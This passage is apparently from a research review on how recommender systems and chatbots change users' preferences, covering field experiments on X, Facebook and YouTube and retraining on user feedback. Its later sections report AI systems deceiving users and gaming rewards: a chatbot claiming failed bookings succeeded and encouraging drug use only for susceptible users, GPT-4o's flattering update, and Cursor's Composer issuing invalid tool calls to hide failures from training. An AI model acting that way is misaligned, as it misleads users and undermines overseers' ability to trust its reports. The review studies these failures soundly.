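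In all, they examine eight ways of scoring a system's behaviour when preferences can change:

| Scored by | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections; raters who judge finished answers can similarly reward a chatbot for flattery |
| Initial preferences | Locks them in, or pursues an ambition the person comes to regret |
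| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on them, and still makes the poet miserable |
| Preferences at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The next step alone | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and pursuing them can still change the person |
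| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

These failures occur in small invented examples, and each method works in some of them. A second story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's raises a more serious difficulty. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even when tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule that uses only the numbers can't treat the two cases differently.

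So some influence is welcome, and a ban on all of it would also rule out good teachers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change from permissible change and from manipulation. It argues that people have preferences about what they prefer and how they come to prefer it. The viewer might be pleased that she now repairs bicycles, but object if the app had got her there by hiding everything else. By one standard the paper discusses, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and a log of clicks contains little evidence of whether it did.

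Hiding an incentive is less restrictive than penalising every change. Krueger and colleagues note that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give it an incentive to preserve them, so people remain free to change their minds after a good argument. However, the system can still change their preferences by accident.

### Longer horizons on real platforms

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations that researchers built so that changing users would increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that not every real setting has this property, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can learn to change users when doing so increases the reward, but they don't show that real tastes are pliable enough, or change quickly enough,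 for this to increase the reward in practice.

Companies are nevertheless training systems to be rewarded for what users do later. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that Kuaishou tested on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in November and December 2024. The system is designed to build lasting relationships between viewers and video creators. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent, which is considered a large gain at Kuaishou's scale.

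*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the image-sharing site Pinterest, uses a shorter horizon, a single visit. It reports that reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 per cent on a video platform. The engineers trained the system on simulated users, whose reactions came from the platform's existing model of immediate responses. Those reactions depend on a fixed profile of the user and on the latest items shown, so the system could learn that one video makes another more appealing a few minutes later. It could not learn to change someone over several months, because nothing after the end of the visit affected its reward. The reward also kept the system close to the existing model's predictions, which Ben Ayed and colleagues consider an advantage.

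They described reinforcement learning as still scarce on the largest platforms. But a company can reward later behaviour without it, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) show in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Their system now runs on Pinterest's home feed, search, related images and notifications. It gives a recommended image credit for what the user does later in the same visit, such as saving or downloading other images. The later the action, the less credit the image gets. An ordinary predictive model can learn to estimate this credit the same way it estimates clicks.

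Wang and colleagues chose these signals by studying people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth tended to precede this change, but shallow browsing across many topics did not, after accounting for the number of images seen. The signals therefore favour what occasional users tend to do before they become regular ones. The company is looking for this change in its users, though the correlations don't establish that recommending such images causes it. People may also come back more often because the site has become more useful to them.

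Live testing adds another time horizon, the length of the test. Suppose a company gives each of several models its own group of users for a month and keeps the model with the best retention. This is similar to population-based training. Each model's result includes its effect on its users during that month, even if the model predicts only the next click. Moving users between models during the test would resemble context swapping, but it would also make retention harder to measure, and measuring retention is usually the purpose of the test.

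Like a log of clicks, the published gains in viewing, saving and return visits don't show whether a system found what people want or changed it.

### A target without a destination

A system that learns to change its users meets only part of the definition of steering. It has the means, because it chooses what they see, and its target is the reward. But it may contain no representation of what the users will be like afterwards.

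In the simulated news feed, Q-learning estimated future clicks from how many articles each source had supplied and how many of them the user had clicked on. Its strategy made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing, although nothing in those estimates described anyone's politics. Population-based training doesn't need an estimate of the future, since it duplicates whichever copy has the better score.

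Where users end up then depends on which tastes happen to be the most rewarding to serve. In the 2022 simulation, users gathered in one region because people there chose more predictably. If that region had been on the other side of the circle, users would have gathered there instead under the same reward. A company can therefore set a precise target without choosing, or even considering, what its users will come to like.

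Forecasting how a recommender would change its users could supply what is missing. In the same work, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. They did not give it the users' tastes or the rule by which those tastes changed, but they did have to assume how choices depend on tastes. The network's forecasts were too favourable to the recommender that ignored shifts in taste, but still ranked it below the one trained to avoid them. If forecasts were that reliable for real people, a company could roughly predict how a new recommender would change their tastes before releasing it. It would still need a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use the tastes people would develop with a random feed as their standard, but a random feed also influences people. In the opinion model of Rossi and colleagues,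 it moved a reader's opinion halfway to neutral.

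## What have field experiments and simulations of platforms found?

Researchers can simulate the whole loop only by assuming how people react. Field experiments let them observe real reactions, but these experiments usually change the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks, while the platform keeps retraining its shared model on everyone's behaviour.

Field experiments compare people whose feed has changed with people whose feed has stayed the same, so they can't measure the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. That includes the shared model, the people who make the posts and videos, and everything users picked up from the platform before the experiment began. Companies' own A/B tests, which try out product changes on random groups of users, usually have the same limitation.

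### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment that summer without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them a few dollars to keep to it. The 4,965 people who completed the experiment took part for seven weeks on average. About 85 per cent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

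Before the experiment, 76 per cent of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one, so the study was in effect two experiments. In one, some of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one. In the other, some of the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not.

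| After seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
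| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. The size of the political shifts is uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1 to 9, 1 to 10 and 2 to 13 points. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a detectable effect, because the second experiment had three times as many participants as the first.

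Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. The shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. That feed also contained 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts and 27 per cent more posts by political activists, but 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations.

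People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had left it off. This estimate comes from a small subsample, but it suggests that going back to the chronological feed would not have undone the change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

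### Why switching off cannot undo the past

The asymmetry makes sense if the algorithm affects a user's opinions in two ways. Let $c$ be the effect of the posts it currently selects, and $h$ the lasting effect of its past selections, for example through the accounts she now follows. A user who switches the algorithm on gains both effects, so comparing her with someone who leaves it off measures $c + h$. A user who switches it off loses $c$ but keeps $h$, so comparing her with someone who leaves it on, and therefore has both, measures only $-c$.

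On the index of political attitudes, the first comparison gave 0.12 and the second 0.02. Taken at face value, these results put $c$ at about −0.02, or practically zero, and $h$ after seven weeks at about 0.14. Among long-standing users $h$ might be much larger, but switching the algorithm off would give the same result whatever the size of $h$, so this kind of experiment can't measure the effect the loop has already had.

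The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a press release about the experiment, calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first". It is less surprising given the models in which tastes have no tendency to return to where they started, so a viewer who stops using the app keeps the tastes she had when she stopped.

This explanation assumes that both groups of users react alike, but they had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those with the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But people who want control over their feed might respond differently to an algorithm, and reweighting by age or education would not correct for that. Switching the algorithm on and then off again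 for the same people would be a better test.

The result is also specific to X in the summer of 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known null result comes from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 American election. The researchers moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with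 politically mixed audiences. Yet the switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) described a companion experiment in which a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users had no reshared posts in their feeds for three months. This had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions either.

The chronological-feed experiment is consistent with the findings on X, because its participants switched an algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. It is evidence that $c$ was small, or that changes in different kinds of content cancelled out, but it could not measure $h$. The political scientist Kevin Munger raised a similar objection on his blog *Never Met a Science*. He argued that even an experiment this large cannot alter a platform's history or its effects on the people who create the content. He was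 frustrated by headlines suggesting that Facebook might not have ruined politics, which the experiments could not have shown.

Gauthier and colleagues point to other experiments that found political effects. In some, people stopped using Facebook altogether, so they also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they had come to follow. This reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Another team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's algorithmic feeds on X, which influenced affective polarisation. Current ranking can therefore matter, at least when the change targets the content that provokes hostility, whereas replacing a whole feed with a chronological one changes many things at once.

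### Slanted recommendations and automated viewers on YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the common fear that recommenders polarise users. Two of the researchers, Chaney and Stewart, had also worked on the simulation in which retraining made users' behaviour more alike. The team built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and recommendations and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

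In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four. A balanced recommender always offered two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

The slanted recommender raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. Picking at random would have produced a shift of only about 12 points, because a single choice from the other side reverses the slant of the next list.

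Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted recommender made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations draw people in by becoming more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalation had no detectable effect, although moderates moved slightly towards whichever side the videos took. The real YouTube recommendations that Liu and colleagues had collected didn't escalate, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

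Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long compared with the median of 101 seconds in similar persuasion experiments but very short compared with years of using YouTube. The recommendations also did not use participants' viewing histories, and no model was retrained on their choices. The experiments are therefore good evidence against rapid mass persuasion on these two issues, but they didn't test what happens when a system and its users keep learning from each other.

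*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) included personalisation by using bots, automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of real Americans. Most of the 125 histories came from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions: one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

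On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with centrist viewing habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

The first half of this conclusion depends on what counts as a preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define it as the difference between what the person watched and what the bot following recommendations watched. But some of the tastes this comparison counts as the person's own may have come from YouTube's earlier recommendations. The bots can show where the recommender would have taken her next, given her history, but not how much it had contributed to that history.

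A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube responds when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of switching, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adapted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

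In the two-line model of the viewer and her app, this experiment measures $b$, the speed at which the app follows the viewer. If the sidebar had closed 95 per cent of the gap after 30 videos, $b$ would be roughly 0.1 per video. The experiment cannot measure $a$, the speed at which a viewer's taste follows the app, because bots have no tastes. The bots also did months of viewing in two or three days, which left little time for the slower retraining of the shared model. The findings apply only to YouTube on desktop computers since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

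### More variety for each person, less for the crowd

Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in what a whole population chooses. Suppose ten people each go to a different café ten times, so all ten cafés are equally busy. An app then sends everyone to the same five cafés, twice each. Each person now visits more cafés, but half the cafés have no customers. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

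They often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single item gets all the attention. In the example, the Gini coefficient across cafés rises from 0 to 0.5.

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, simulated an app that recommends places to visit, using data from Foursquare, a service on which people recorded where they went. Their New York data covered 1,083 people and 23,459 venues. They trained recommenders on the first 210 days of data, then simulated people's visits over the remaining 94 days, retraining the recommenders every week. The real data determined when each person went out and what kind of place they wanted, such as a restaurant, and the simulation picked the specific venue.

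The simulated person followed a recommendation with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise she returned to a familiar place or explored a new one, according to a standard model of human movement.

The strongest effects came from MultiVAE, a recommender based on deep learning. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the average Gini coefficient of individuals' visits fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, so people spread their visits more evenly. But the coefficient across all venues rose by 47 per cent, to 0.7, because people were discovering the same places. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and venues in the original data, but 57 per cent of the new links in the simulation. Data from Tokyo gave similar results, and retraining every day instead of every week made little difference.

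Another recommender, ItemKNN, lowered the coefficient across venues by 7 per cent, to 0.44. It is an older method that suggests places similar to those a person already visits. LightGCN, which was the best of the seven recommenders at predicting real visits, slightly reduced inequality between venues unless everyone followed it all the time, so accuracy did not require concentrating visits. If real cities work like this, a company that picks one of these methods on accuracy alone is also deciding how visitors are distributed between venues.

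Barlacchi and colleagues applied a similar design to purchases from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, with monthly retraining and adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. On the Amazon data, one of the recommenders, SpectralCF, raised the Gini coefficient across products from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, coffee sold 36 per cent more at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while electrical outlets sold 86 per cent less. The effect on music was much milder, and the top tracks gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them.

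After the two years, individual consumption was generally more even when adoption was high, as the paradox predicts, although the difference was small on the Amazon data. But within each simulation, individual consumption became less even from month to month. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain in individual variety illusory and conclude that the loop gradually narrows what people consume.

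Yet the same decline occurred when nobody followed any recommendations, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80 per cent of their options were already popular, either with everyone or with them personally, which alone encourages repetition. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users with and without recommendations at the same date, and by that standard much of the gain in variety on Last.fm is real.

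The measure covers only items that a person has consumed at least once, so someone who alternates between two songs scores as well as someone who plays fifty songs equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute SpectralCF's gain on Last.fm to listeners dividing their attention differently among familiar music.

Mauro and colleagues describe their work as a "what-if analysis". Experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results. According to the review by Barlacchi and colleagues, some found that recommendations broadened individual choice while concentrating overall demand, but others, including research on Spotify, found that recommendations narrowed what each person consumed.

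### What no public study has measured

The experiment on X measured how a feed changes people, and the YouTube bot study measured how quickly recommendations respond to a change in viewing. No public study appears to have measured both effects in the same people over the same period. Without such a study, researchers can't tell which model of coupled learners describes a real platform.

The effect of retraining is even harder to isolate. When an experiment changes some people's feeds, their behaviour enters the training data for the shared model, which then serves the comparison group too. To measure this effect, researchers would need separate populations, each with a model trained only on its own data, and the linked records that Pedreschi and colleagues ask for. Mauro and colleagues note that only platform companies currently have the technical and legal means to observe the full loop.

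These experiments also don't capture how creators respond. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the supply of videos largely fixed, as nearly all research on YouTube does. On X, an algorithm that promotes activists might lead more people to write like activists. Their posts would also reach chronological feeds, so an experiment comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds would underestimate the algorithm's influence.

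None of these field experiments lasted longer than about three months. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party identification and affective polarisation may be too rigid to change in that time. An experiment lasting several years might show a change, but it would need a comparison group willing to go without an algorithmic feed for just as long.

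## What happens when chatbots and coding agents learn from their users?

Field experiments on feeds can't isolate the effect of retraining, but several companies that make chatbots and coding tools have described what happened when they retrained on their own users' reactions. Training can also produce more surprises in these systems, because a feed chooses among videos that people have already made, whereas a chatbot composes every reply and can learn behaviour that nobody supplied.

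### How a conversation returns to the model

Suppose the viewer with the bicycles asks a chatbot whether she can mend a cracked frame with glue. Her conversation can influence later answers by four routes:

- She rates the reply, and the company uses her rating as a reward signal.
- The company computes a reward signal from what she does next, such as complaining or coming back the following day.
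- The chatbot stores a note that she restores old bicycles and reads it before answering her next question.
- The text of the conversation enters the training data for a later model.

The stored note works like a feed's profile of one viewer and affects only the answers that one user gets. The other three routes involve retraining the model, so they can change the answers everyone gets.

Memory alone is enough for a user and a chatbot to influence each other. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that someone using a chatbot with memory is responding to a version of it that her past conversations helped create. By her 500th exchange, the chatbot may differ noticeably from what it was in her tenth. They offer this as a framework for research and did not measure the difference.

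*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how stored information about users affects sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong. The researchers gave 14 language models 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and their profiles were synthetic, and real memories are often patchier, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens in practice.

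### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also included changes to memory and fresher data.

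Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable reactions than to the testers' unease and released the update.

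OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from the same week, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

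OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have" combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the ratings signal, so readers can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

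The A/B tests were badly suited to catching the problem. The results OpenAI looked at included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests partly measured whether the model had learned to get the ratings it was trained to get. Return visits would not have revealed the problem either. Four employees recalled that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily, according to New York Times reporting republished by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, describes daily and weekly return rates as the company's key measures of success for ChatGPT. OpenAI later promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if it measured satisfaction by something other than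 return visits.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the standard mathematical description, training does not invent answers. It changes how often the model gives each answer $y$ that it could already have given:

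$$\pi_{\beta}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of the answer before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its answers. In the middle column below, agreement always earns 1 point and correction earns nothing. In the right-hand column, correction always earns 1 point, while one in ten agreeing answers is especially charming and earns 3 points, and the rest earn nothing.

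| Strength of training, $\beta$ | Agreement, if raters prefer it | Agreement, if raters usually prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 2 | 65% | 58% |

In the right-hand column, correction has the higher average reward, and light training makes the model more honest. Stronger training makes it more sycophantic, because the exponential gives the most weight to the rare answers with the highest scores, which here are sycophantic. A company that checked a lightly trained version could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a heavily trained one. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement, subtracted from the reward, that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its initial level.

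The result also depends on how often the model agreed before this training. If it had agreed in only 1 per cent of its answers, the figure in the middle column would reach 7 per cent at the greatest strength, not 65. Earlier stages of training determine that starting rate, and two papers from late 2026 suggest that those stages contribute more to the problem than people usually think.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three openly documented models through training. Such models first learn to predict text, then learn from examples of good answers (instruction tuning), and then from preferences between answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the models already had at least 92 per cent of their later score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered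 it in most of the others. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences between answers. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed a good deal. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people recruited for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

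They also replaced human raters with a language model that graded answers against written criteria. One set, for "social harmony", included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. A small model trained with 20 such sets, each chosen because it seemed likely to encourage agreement, agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 36.9 per cent when trained with the opposite criteria. Training can apparently encourage flattery even when no user has asked for it.

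None of this rules out the thumbs-up button as a cause in OpenAI's case. The open models went through a fixed course of training, whereas OpenAI added a signal from its users to a product in which another signal had been limiting flattery. The formula of Shapira and colleagues allows both explanations, since earlier training can produce the flattering answers and ratings can then make them more common.

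### From simulated users to real ones

Before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied a more extreme possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle with each new version until the ratings stopped improving.

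Although the model had undergone safety training, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Honest reports of the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them to give in because they rewarded it for doing so.

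Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information, encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model. A company that looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem too.

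The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the retrained chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, for example by questioning the weather in New York.

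The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what behaviour training can produce when users reward it, but not how many real people would do so. Incentive theory also predicts more manipulation when a system learns from longer interactions, but exploratory runs with up to ten steps didn't produce a significant increase. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

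Researchers at Meta later tried a milder version of this with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a Love reaction (a heart). They used its predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting chatbots in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

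| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation is ending pleasantly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship.

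The 28 per cent increase is statistically solid but small in absolute terms. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart before, so the increase added 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. The new model's tone also affected the 99,872 replies in each 100,000 that received no heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to still be active a week or two later, but they did not test whether the extra hearts made anyone stay.

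Nothing in this test resembled the deception that Williams and colleagues had produced. But the published results are averages over all users or over types of conversation, so they would not reveal a chatbot that treated a small, vulnerable group differently.

### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains far more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which had received five major updates in about a year. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how acceptance becomes a reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

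$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when the chance exceeds 25 per cent. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

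In March 2026 *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs automated tests to catch serious regressions and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short partly so that the training data comes from the version it is training, since a model can more easily overshoot if it learns from reactions to an older one.

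In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which removed the failure from the training data. Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

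In the other case, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but this reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

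Both habits arose because a model could avoid a likely penalty by not attempting the task. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 1 point, and a task has a 30 per cent chance of success. Attempting it earns −0.4 points on average, so any option that earns 0 is better. In Tab, engineers had deliberately set the reward for making no suggestion at 0, to discourage poor suggestions. In Composer, they had accidentally left a similar way to avoid the penalty.

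Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. They treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report. That fairly describes how Cursor handled these two cases, though monitoring exposed the needless questions, rather than a large number of complaints. Complaints also depend on what users notice, so an edit that remains in a codebase may be good or may contain a mistake nobody has found yet.

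### Failures that customers thank

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when users can't see mistakes. He ran 127 simulated deployments of small language models, some lasting a simulated year. Each model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful, and the judge varied between experiments.

Most of the deployments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer describes. The models began with an average score of 13 out of 100.

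| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | – |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that accepted only clear approval | 45 | 15 on day 60 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | – |

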